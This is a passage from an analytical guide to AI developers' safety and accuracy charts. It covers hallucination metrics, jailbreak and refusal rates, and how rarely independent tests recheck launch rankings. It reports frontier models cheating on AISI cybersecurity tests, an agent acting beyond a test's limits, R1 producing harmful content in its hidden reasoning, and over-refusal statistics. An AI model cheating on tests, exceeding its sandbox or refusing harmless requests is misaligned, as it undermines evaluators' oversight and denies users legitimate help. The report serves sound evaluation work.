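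The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* compares how often five models from different developers broke the rules of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The rates were 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the difference between Sol and Mythos Preview is slightly larger than the margin of error, but the difference between Sol and Opus 4.7 is within it.

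OpenAI's own chart also shows lower rates of misaligned behaviour for all three Claude models than for Sol, and OpenAI had little reason to flatter a competitor. These results fit Anthropic's suspicion that it was ahead of OpenAI on alignment before Astra. They don't directly confirm the Opus 4.5 chart, since they cover later models and different behaviour.

The chart also supports one of Anthropic's claims about its own models. At the Opus 5 launch, Anthropic said that Opus 5 followed the company's written principles better than Fable 5 and was its safest model yet at avoiding reckless actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI, using different scenarios, measured misaligned outcomes at 11.5% for Opus 5 and 18.3% for Fable 5, which matches the order Anthropic had reported.

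Claude compares less favourably with Sol in AISI's investigation of a security incident at AISI than on OpenAI's chart, where Fable 5 did slightly better than Sol. In 122 test runs, AISI found 19 cases in which an agent had acted beyond the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, was responsible for 17, and Sol for two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and Sol 35, so the number of runs can't explain the gap. However, AISI was investigating an incident rather than ranking models, and it notes that the 19 cases were not separate incidents. The counts show that Mythos 5 can seriously exceed a test's limits, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much more often it does so than Sol.

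## Hallucination and factual-accuracy charts

In November 2025, Google's new Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct answers than any other model on an independent test of factual knowledge, but it also had one of the highest hallucination rates, at 88%. A model that answers almost every question will get more right and more wrong, so which model ranks first can depend on the measure.

### Five scores from the same answers

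Suppose two models take a 100-question test on which they may decline to answer. Model A gets 55 right and 40 wrong, and declines 5. Model B gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and declines 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right ÷ all questions | 55% | 30% | A |
| Wrong answers per question | Wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 20% | B |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 40 of 45 (89%) | 20 of 70 (29%) | B |
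| Net score | Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 15 | 10 | A |
| Errors among answers given | Wrong ÷ questions answered | 40 of 95 (42%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | B, narrowly |

The table uses the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as i / (p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. An answer is partially correct if it is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the right answer is 24.8. The invented example has no partially correct answers.

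This rate measures how often a model says something false when it fails to give the right answer. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance that an answer is false. In the example, that chance is 42% for A and 40% for B, so B's answers are hardly more reliable than A's. B makes fewer errors mainly because it answers fewer questions.

The rate can also get worse when a model improves. If A learned the answers to the five questions it had declined, it would have 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 89% to 100%, even though it made no new errors.

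The net score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If it subtracted w points instead, A would score 55 − 40w and B would score 30 − 20w, which are equal at w = 1.25. B is therefore better for anyone who loses more than 1.25 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, which is probably true of someone checking a drug dose.

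Both measures can also favor models that decline to answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. But all 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions.

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no web access or documents and are told to answer only if they are confident. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives. Most answers are short names, dates or numbers, which leaves little room for bias towards Google's own models. With this many questions, chance should shift an accuracy score by little more than one point.

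### Google's table for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind published a table comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on two tests of factual accuracy. SimpleQA Verified consists of short questions that a model must answer from memory. FACTS combines several kinds of factual task. The table below lists those scores alongside results from AA-Omniscience.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience net score |
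|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | 70.5% | 53% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.9% | 50.8% | At most 39% | 51% or 89%, depending on the setting | Between 0 and 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 50.4% | Under 33% | 48% | Below 0 |

The Gemini 3 Pro results come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the Sonnet 4.5 hallucination rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The limits on the other scores follow from the published rankings. For example, Sonnet 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 48% and a negative net score, so it must have answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly.

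GPT-5.1's hallucination rate is the least certain figure. The Decoder gives 81% for the model at its high reasoning setting, but Jackson and colleagues report that figure for the older GPT-5. It can't be right for GPT-5.1 at that setting if the model also had a positive net score, as The Decoder reports. With at most 39% of answers right, an 81% rate would put the net score at about −10 or lower. mr-branding (2025), a blog that copied Artificial Analysis' rankings two weeks after the Gemini launch, lists 51% for the high setting and 89% for another entry without that label. Google's table lists the model only as "GPT-5.1". It therefore hallucinated either much less than Gemini 3 Pro or about as much, depending on the setting.

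The independent AA-Omniscience results are consistent with Google's ranking on accuracy, the measure Google charted. Gemini 3 Pro came first again, at least 14 points ahead of both rivals, and also had the highest net score. Sonnet 4.5 did better only on hallucination rate, a different measure that Google hadn't charted. The agreement on accuracy makes it unlikely that Gemini 3 Pro led on SimpleQA Verified only because Google had written the test. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, SimpleQA Verified is a 1,000-question revision of an OpenAI benchmark, meant to correct problems such as wrong labels and repeated questions.

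The results do weaken a claim in the text of Google's announcement. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google cites the 72.1% as progress on factual accuracy and describes the model as highly capable across many subjects "with a high degree of reliability". On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 41% of the questions wrongly and declined, or partly answered, only about 6%, almost exactly the same pattern as model A. Artificial Analysis chose hard questions, so everyday users would see fewer errors, but a reliable model should decline more often when questions are hard. Google had given Artificial Analysis access before the release, according to the firm's *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), and the firm still published the 88% hallucination rate on launch day.

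Google could have addressed reliability by splitting the failures on SimpleQA Verified into wrong answers and refusals to guess. Sonnet 4.5 failed to answer 70.7% of the questions correctly, but readers can't tell how often it gave a wrong answer. If each model had the same hallucination rate there as on AA-Omniscience, Sonnet 4.5 would have been wrong on about 34% of all questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 25%. Gemini 3 Pro would have given fewer wrong answers despite its much worse hallucination rate, because it answered far more questions correctly. The rates may well differ between the two tests, but the example shows why a buyer needs both accuracy and the hallucination rate.

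### Recalling facts and summarising documents

FACTS combines abilities that a buyer may need to assess separately. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* lists the benchmark's four parts as visual understanding, internal knowledge, web search and text-based evidence. In the text-based part, called grounding, a model has to base its response on a supplied document. The software company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard for a similar task, in which models summarise a document and a statement counts as false if the document doesn't support it.

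Errors in these tests have a different cause from errors on AA-Omniscience. The model is given the facts, so it has little reason to decline, and it fails by adding or distorting something. A low error rate on a summarising test is useful to a law firm that wants summaries of its own contracts, but it is weak evidence of whether the model will invent a court case when asked about the law from memory. Likewise, a high score for recalling facts is weak evidence of how accurately a model will use a document. Aigazine's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads AI rankings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 on the recall part of FACTS and 69.0 on grounding, which tests the use of a document, but the two parts may differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that the model is worse at one than the other.

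VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* describes the same division between facts in supplied data and facts from memory or the web. A single average hides this division, since two models could have the same FACTS score even if one was better at using documents and the other at recall.

Outsiders also couldn't check the FACTS scores at launch because Google kept the benchmarks private, describing them in its table as "held out internal". Google DeepMind (2025) published the suite three weeks later, on 9 December, with a slightly lower score of 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Aigazine reports 61.8% for the older GPT-5 and just under 50% for GPT-5.1, the OpenAI model on Google's launch table. Google had a good reason to use GPT-5.1, which was OpenAI's newest model. But Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5, OpenAI's best model on this test, by about 7 points, whereas the launch table shows a lead of nearly 20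 over GPT-5.1.

### xAI's hallucination claims

xAI made three quite different claims about hallucination in eight months. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the launch post of 17 November 2025, has a section called "Reduced Hallucinations" that compares the model only with xAI's own Grok 4 Fast. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* reports that the rate fell from 12.09% to 4.22%. On FActScore, a public test with 500 questions about people's lives, the error rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%.

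xAI used real questions from its users and let both models search the web. It split each response into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and found the percentage with major or minor errors. It then averaged these percentages over all responses. This gives a short response as much weight as a long one. If one response has one error in 2 claims and another has one error in 20, the average is 27.5%, although only 9% of all the claims are wrong.

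The 4.22% rate therefore can't be compared with one from AA-Omniscience, where models have no search tools and the denominator excludes correct answers. mr-branding lists 72% on that test for Grok 4.1 Fast, a related version, and both figures could be correct.

Scores on the same benchmark can also be misleading to compare when the test conditions differ. OpenAI charted FActScore error rates for GPT-5 and other OpenAI models, ranging from 3.7% to 37.7%. xAI reported a lower rate, 2.97%, for Grok 4.1, but it had search on, while OpenAI had turned web browsing off. Search makes it much easier to get the facts in a biography right. Neither company included the other's models or claimed this comparison, but a reader who combined the two charts would get a ranking that mostly reflected web access.

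With Grok 4.20 in spring 2026, xAI moved from comparing its own models to claiming a lead over all competitors. xAI's developer documentation page, *Grok 4.20*, credits the model with "the lowest hallucination rate on the market" but gives no figure, date or test. The claim is probably based on AA-Omniscience, on which Grok 4.20 Beta had a hallucination rate of 22%. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Artificial Analysis called this a record. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, a listing for customers who use the model there, has nearly the same sentence but claims "extremely low hallucination rates", which doesn't depend on how other models perform.

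The model that held the record changed often:

| Period | Lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% |
| Spring 2026 | Grok 4.20 Beta | 22% |
| Late April 2026 | Grok 4.20 v2 | 17% |
| Early September 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B | 1% |
| November 2026, revised questions | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The original Grok 4.20 had lost first place by late April, when Artificial Analysis listed an updated version at 17%. By September, no Grok model was in the lowest three. xAI's claim was true for a time on one test, but it included neither a date nor the name of the test, so a customer who read it later could not tell whether it was still true.

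Even Grok's record depends on which entries count. An earlier Artificial Analysis ranking lists Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, which would have beaten Grok, but that figure is almost certainly a mistake because the firm had measured the model at 48% in November.

The September leader also shows that a model can set a record for low hallucination while knowing little. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, gave a false answer to only 1% of the questions it failed to get right, and declined or partly answered the other 99%. This is sensible behaviour, but few buyers would choose the model as a source of facts.

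### Grok 4.5

xAI's own next models gave up the low rate. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate rose from 25% for Grok 4.3 to 54% for Grok 4.5, while accuracy rose from 35% to 52% and the net score from 18 to 26. Grok 4.5 is therefore better than its predecessor on two measures and much worse on the third.

By a rough calculation from the published rates, Grok 4.3 got 35% of the questions right and 16% wrong, and left about 49% unanswered or only partly answered. Grok 4.5 got 52% right and 26% wrong, and left about 22%. Grok 4.5 gave many more answers, and nearly the same share of them were wrong (33%, compared with 32% for Grok 4.3). A user who asks Grok 4.5 a hard question is therefore more likely to get an answer, and that answer is about as trustworthy as before. The doubled hallucination rate makes the change look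 worse than this.

The upgrade could still be a bad one for some customers, because Grok 4.3 is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Artificial Analysis describes this as a common pattern, in which larger models contain more knowledge but also answer more confidently. Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor. Size doesn't make the increase inevitable, though. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate of Google's next model was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, at about 50%. Its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 55% compared with 56% in an updated result for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had evidently made the model better at detecting gaps in its knowledge. By the same arithmetic, wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions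 to about 22%.

Axios reported that Elon Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. The phrase is too vague to test directly, but on AA-Omniscience the older Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Grok 4.5, with a slightly lower hallucination rate and a higher net score (about 32 by calculation).

### The independent standing in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launch post gave no rival scores for its hallucination test, but AA-Omniscience allows a partial comparison. In early September 2026, Astra had a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, effectively a tie. Fable 5.1 was more accurate, at 67%, so it must also have given more wrong answers, about 24% of all questions compared with at most about 21% for Astra. OpenAI's 4.2% figure concerns false statements that Astra makes about its own capabilities, so AA-Omniscience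 can't be used to check it.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell as a result, so a score from before the change can't be compared with one from after it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader on each measure in November:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers per question | Hallucination rate | Net score |
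|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | About 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under 50% | 2% to 4% | 4% | 46 or lower |

The approximate figures follow from the published ones. For instance, Argon's accuracy must be under 50%, because it made so few errors that a higher accuracy would have put it among the top three on net score. Google could truthfully advertise the lowest hallucination rate, and Anthropic the highest accuracy.

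Carbon has the strongest all-round result. Fable 5.1 answered about 9% more of the questions correctly than Carbon but also got about 17% more of them wrong, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That could be true for someone who wants leads and will check each one. Argon is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right one does good. The Fable 5.1 entry may include answers from a fallback model.

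There is little sign that developers have improved their scores by training on the 10% of questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, and models that did well on one set did well on the other.

The November leaders may already be out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are not among the leaders on any of the three measures, possibly because Artificial Analysis compiled the standings before those models came out.

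## Refusal and jailbreak charts

Declining more questions can lower a model's hallucination rate, and it also improves the model's score on a test of harmful requests. A refusal chart therefore needs to show both the share of harmful requests a model answers, often called its violation rate, and the share of harmless requests it refuses, its false refusal rate.

Suppose testers send two models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests each. Model A refuses all 200. Model B answers four of the harmful requests and refuses three of the harmless ones. On a chart of harmful requests answered, Model A looks better, with 0% to Model B's 4%, although it is useless for ordinary questions. Only the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests refused, shows this problem, at 100% for Model A and 3% for Model B. That rate is just as misleading alone, because a model that answered everything would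 score a perfect 0%.

### Meta's comparisons in 2023 and 2024

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) compared Meta's new chat models with ChatGPT and three open models, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. The test used 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations, all written to provoke a harmful response. Three people rated each response from 1 to 5, and it counted as a violation if a majority rated it 1 or 2 (unsafe). Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of its rivals. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna.

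Touvron and colleagues warned that the set of prompts was limited and the ratings subjective. They also wrote that their content standards were "likely to be biased towards" Llama 2-Chat. High agreement among the raters doesn't remove this bias, because people who apply the same slanted guidelines can agree with each other. As a partial check, Meta had GPT-4 compare responses without following Meta's guidelines.

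Falcon's results show why the violation rate wasn't enough. Falcon had about the same violation rate as the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat but a lower average rating (3.88 compared with 4.45). Its answers were usually only one or two sentences long, and raters often judged them safe but unhelpful. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it had lacked time to red-team it sufficiently, so outsiders couldn't repeat this comparison.

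Meta measured false refusals only for its own model. Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Without the same figures for ChatGPT, readers couldn't tell whether Llama 2-Chat had achieved its low violation rate by refusing more harmless requests.

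A year later, Meta plotted violation and false refusal rates for Llama 3 and three competitors in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but did not name the competitors. Two were commercial systems that Meta reached through an API, and the third was an open model that Meta ran itself. Meta's largest model, Llama 3 405B, combined with its Llama Guard filter, was at least as safe as both commercial systems in every language tested, with a competitive false refusal rate. Without the filter, Llama 3 had a much lower violation rate than the open competitor but refused more harmless requests.

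In English, Llama Guard cut Llama 3's violations by 86% but roughly doubled its false refusals, an increase that a chart of violations alone would not have shown.

Meta explained in a footnote that it had anonymised the competitors because its benchmarks were internal and nobody outside could reproduce the numbers. That is true of the exact scores, but if the chart had named the models instead of using labels like "Comp. 2", readers could run them on a public test to see whether the order holds. They could also check whether the rival models were current.

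Meta did name rivals elsewhere in the paper, on a prompt-injection benchmark, even though Llama 3 was more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro.

*FalseReject* (2025), a later study by outside researchers, measured how often two named models, Llama 3.1 405B (the version Meta released) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused prompts from five over-refusal test sets. Llama refused fewer on four of them, including OR-Bench (5.3% versus 8.5%) and the study's own set (42.5% versus 58.1%). Claude refused slightly fewer on XSTest (13.2% versus 15.2%), a difference of about five prompts. Readers can't tell whether these results support Meta's plot, because Meta didn't disclose whether either commercial competitor was Claude.

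False refusal rates from different tests aren't comparable, since the same Claude model looks permissive on OR-Bench and very cautious on FalseReject.

Refusal rates can also change between versions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts that assign a model a persona from a particular social group. False refusals fell substantially from earlier to later Llama models but rose in Google's Gemma family. The mid-sized Gemma 2 model wrongly refused 13.2% of prompts in a task about judging offensiveness.

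### DeepSeek's comparison for R1

Two developers are known to have compared their models' refusals or jailbreaks with those of named rivals in materials from 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek did so for R1 and, according to a secondary source, Meta did so for Muse Spark. There may be more, because comparisons by Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers other than DeepSeek have not been checked. The count also excludes the ART benchmark, which mixes direct attacks with prompt injection.

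DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without the safety comparison, which appears in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and includes scores that DeepSeek collected in April. For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o sorted the responses into three groups. A safe response addressed the question and warned about the risk, a rejection only declined or gave an irrelevant refusal, and an unsafe response broke the standards. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreak prompts added to the questions.

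The last column of the table follows by subtraction.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Rejected, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Rejected, jailbreaks | Safe answer, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% | 51.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% | 45.1% |
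| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

All the questions were risky, so the rejection rate does not measure false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless questions. DeepSeek counts a low rejection rate as good because it prefers a safe answer with a warning to a bare refusal.

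R1's rank depends almost entirely on DeepSeek's filter, which looks for keywords in a user's question and has DeepSeek-V3 review the flagged conversations. When tested with jailbreaks, R1 had by far the highest unsafe rate without the filter and the second lowest with it. The filtered result is useful to people who use DeepSeek's own service, which includes the filter. DeepSeek states that its rivals' scores also include whatever outside controls their providers use. The unfiltered result is useful to companies that download R1, since they get the model without a filter unless they add their own, as DeepSeek recommends.

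The filter made R1 safer mainly by rejecting 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave both safe and unsafe answers about six times as often as the filtered R1. Customers who care most about preventing harmful output would choose the filtered R1 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice is harder for customers who, like DeepSeek, prefer safe answers to rejections.

DeepSeek's text is sometimes more favourable to R1 than the table. DeepSeek describes R1 as performing "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but 6.6% of R1's answers to those questions were unsafe with the filter and 28.9% without it, the highest unfiltered rate of the six models.

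DeepSeek also compared the models on six public benchmarks. R1 with the filter averaged 95.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 94.6%, where higher is safer. Four of those results came from HELM, a testing platform at Stanford University. On those four, R1 had the lowest average of the six models, at 96.4% compared with 97.1% for Claude. The differences are small, and R1's overall lead over Claude comes entirely from HarmBench, one of the two benchmarks that DeepSeek scored itself. R1 got 89.3% on HarmBench with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

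R1's unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the model's written reasoning. R1 evidently wrote harmful material in its reasoning that it left out of the final answer. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in its tests of reasoning models. A comparison between R1 and a model with hidden reasoning therefore depends on which text the grader reads.

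### Independent tests of R1 and its rivals

Independent tests broadly support DeepSeek's ranking of the unfiltered model. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) found that R1 gave more unsafe responses than GPT-4o, as in DeepSeek's table. GPT-4o's count of 79 unsafe responses came from an earlier study, and nobody had confirmed them by hand. R1 also gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, which isn't in DeepSeek's table.

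The *FlagEval Findings Report* (September 2025) includes newer models from the same three developers. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, so a lower rate is safer.

| Model | Plain harmful requests (120) | Jailbreaks (96) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 0.0% |

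R1's last place is far outside the margin of error. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on plain requests comes from only about seven prompts, so it is not far outside that margin. DeepSeek had also ranked Claude above GPT-4o and GPT-4o above the unfiltered R1, but these results cover different versions of all three, so they are better evidence of the developers' general standing than of how the models DeepSeek charted compare.

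In DeepSeek's table, R1 had a lower unsafe rate than both Claude and GPT-4o when the filter was on. Neither test supports that ranking, most likely because the researchers tested R1 without DeepSeek's filter. If so, their results neither confirm nor contradict the filtered scores.

Filters on the other model can complicate these comparisons too. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports a safety gap between R1 and o3-mini but cautions that its researchers couldn't see all of o3-mini's safety mechanisms. Part of the gap could come from OpenAI's filters rather than its model. Comparing models from the same developer avoids some of this problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, a finding that matches DeepSeek's unfiltered results.

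### Meta's comparison for Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026. *Meta Unveils Muse Spark*, an article on the technology site BestHub, lists refusal rates from Meta's pre-launch safety evaluation. The questions concerned high-risk subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%. The rate was 74.7% for GPT-5.4, 61.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.2% for Kimi K2.5.

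These figures are second-hand, and BestHub gives neither the number of questions nor a false refusal rate. Distinguishing Muse Spark's 2.6-point lead over Opus 4.6 from chance would take about 360 questions per model, while a few dozen would be enough for its lead over GPT-5.4. We have not checked independent tests of these pairs.

The choice of rivals doesn't look selective. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also compared Muse Spark with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, and that Muse Spark trailed all three. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a mode that can split a task among parallel helper agents, and it includes the same three rivals in a table of biology tests. The table has no scores for Opus 4.6 on those tests, perhaps because it refused too many of the questions.

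A refusal rate can also understate a model's safety. In DeepSeek's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected only 3.6% of plain risky questions but answered about 86% of them safely. A chart of refusal rates would have ranked it last, even though only o1 had a lower unsafe rate among the unfiltered entries. GPT-5.4 may likewise have given harmless, partial answers to many of the questions it didn't refuse. Refusal rates are less misleading if Meta's questions asked directly for weapon instructions, since models should usually refuse those.

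Readers also can't assume that Muse Spark's lead holds for other subjects. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), researchers sent about 200 prompts to each of a range of models and sorted the results by type of harm. Across all the models, the non-compliance rate was about 95% for violent crimes but 47% for specialised advice, which covers subjects such as medicine and law. The researchers excluded refusals by the provider's service, so these rates describe the models themselves. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* has a separate section on content safety, and readers would need results of that kind to judge how Muse Spark handles everyday requests.

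### Claims without rival scores

In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that the model "cooperates with misuse less than all other models we tested". The summary names only Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so the statement is not evidence of a lead over OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates "of any recent model", again without naming a competitor.

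Anthropic worded one claim more clearly when it launched Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It said the model had the lowest over-refusal rate "of any recent Claude model", which limits the comparison to its own products. Anthropic also claimed that the model's overall safety profile was as good as or better than that of any other frontier model, but the post's safety chart showed only Claude models.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also avoids more unnecessary refusals. This is a stronger claim than a lower violation rate alone, because Astra couldn't have improved on both measures simply by refusing more. The overview doesn't compare Astra with rival models on either measure, and it gives no scores.

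An outsider who wanted to add rival scores might also end up testing a more cautious Astra than most customers use. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk, including on subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses. A tester who sends thousands of harmful prompts from one account could be flagged this way.

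## How often independent tests reverse the order

The charts covered so far compare a new model with a named rival in at least 36 pairs. Independent tests have confirmed the order shown at launch for two of these pairs and reversed it for none. No qualifying test is known for the other 34, so the rate of reversals is unknown.

### The counting rule

Reversals are counted by pair, where a pair is the new model and one named rival compared on one kind of score. Google's table for Gemini 3 Pro gives four pairs because it compares the model with two rivals on two tests, one of factual recall and one of mixed factual tasks. A retest counts if neither model's developer ran it and it used the same versions of both models. If the gap between the models is larger than the retest's margin of error, the launch order was either kept or reversed. Otherwise, the pair is too close to call.

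Tests by competitors don't count as independent here. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), but each had an interest in the result. A separate table lists tests of successor models and tests that the developer that published the chart helped to build.

The margin of error matters because some outside tests are very small. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker held five conversations with each of three models. It jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. The best and worst results therefore differ by one conversation, and the attacker refused to write some of the attacks meant for Gemini. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) ran ten evaluations per model and found no statistically significant differences, even though the highest and lowest average scores were 34 points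 apart.

OpenAI recommends a stricter standard for controlled comparisons in its guidance on third-party evaluations. The tester should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models and choose the harness in advance. The count includes tests that may not meet all of these conditions, because testers often don't report the settings a reader would need to check them.

### The count

| Score | New model and rivals | Pairs | Launch order | Independent order | Verdict |
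|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | Opus 4.5 ahead | None that qualifies | Never retested |
| Prompt injection | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, GPT-5.5, Muse Spark, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Opus 5 ahead | None | Never retested |
| Prompt injection | Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen 3.8 | 2 | Unchecked | None | Never retested |
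| Prompt injection | Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro | 2 | Rivals ahead | None | Never retested |
| Misaligned behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Opus 4.5 ahead | None | Never retested |
| Misaligned behaviour | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Fable 5 | 3 | Astra ahead | None | Never retested |
| Factual recall | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro ahead | Gemini 3 Pro ahead | Kept |
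| Factual recall | Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro ahead | Gemini 3 Pro ahead | Kept |
| Mixed factual tasks | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro ahead | None | Never retested |
| Unsafe answers | Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, Falcon, MPT, Vicuna | 4 | Llama 2-Chat level or ahead | None | Never retested |
| Unsafe answers | DeepSeek-R1 with filter and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 | 4 | R1 ahead | None | Never retested |
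| Unsafe answers | DeepSeek-R1 without filter and the same four | 4 | Rivals ahead | None that qualifies | Never retested |
| Refusal of high-risk questions | Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 | 4 | Muse Spark ahead | None | Never retested |

Independent tests reversed the order in neither of the 2 pairs they decided. The other 34 of the 36 pairs (94%) are "never retested", which means that no qualifying test is known, though one may exist, particularly for Muse Spark. The total of 36 is a minimum because some charts include rivals that the table leaves out. R1 has two rows because it ranks behind all four rivals without DeepSeek's filter and ahead of them with it.

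Both decided pairs come from the accuracy scores on AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 3 Pro led each rival by at least 14 points. This is one outside test of one new model, so the pairs provide no evidence about prompt injection, misaligned behaviour or refusals.

### Results that don't qualify

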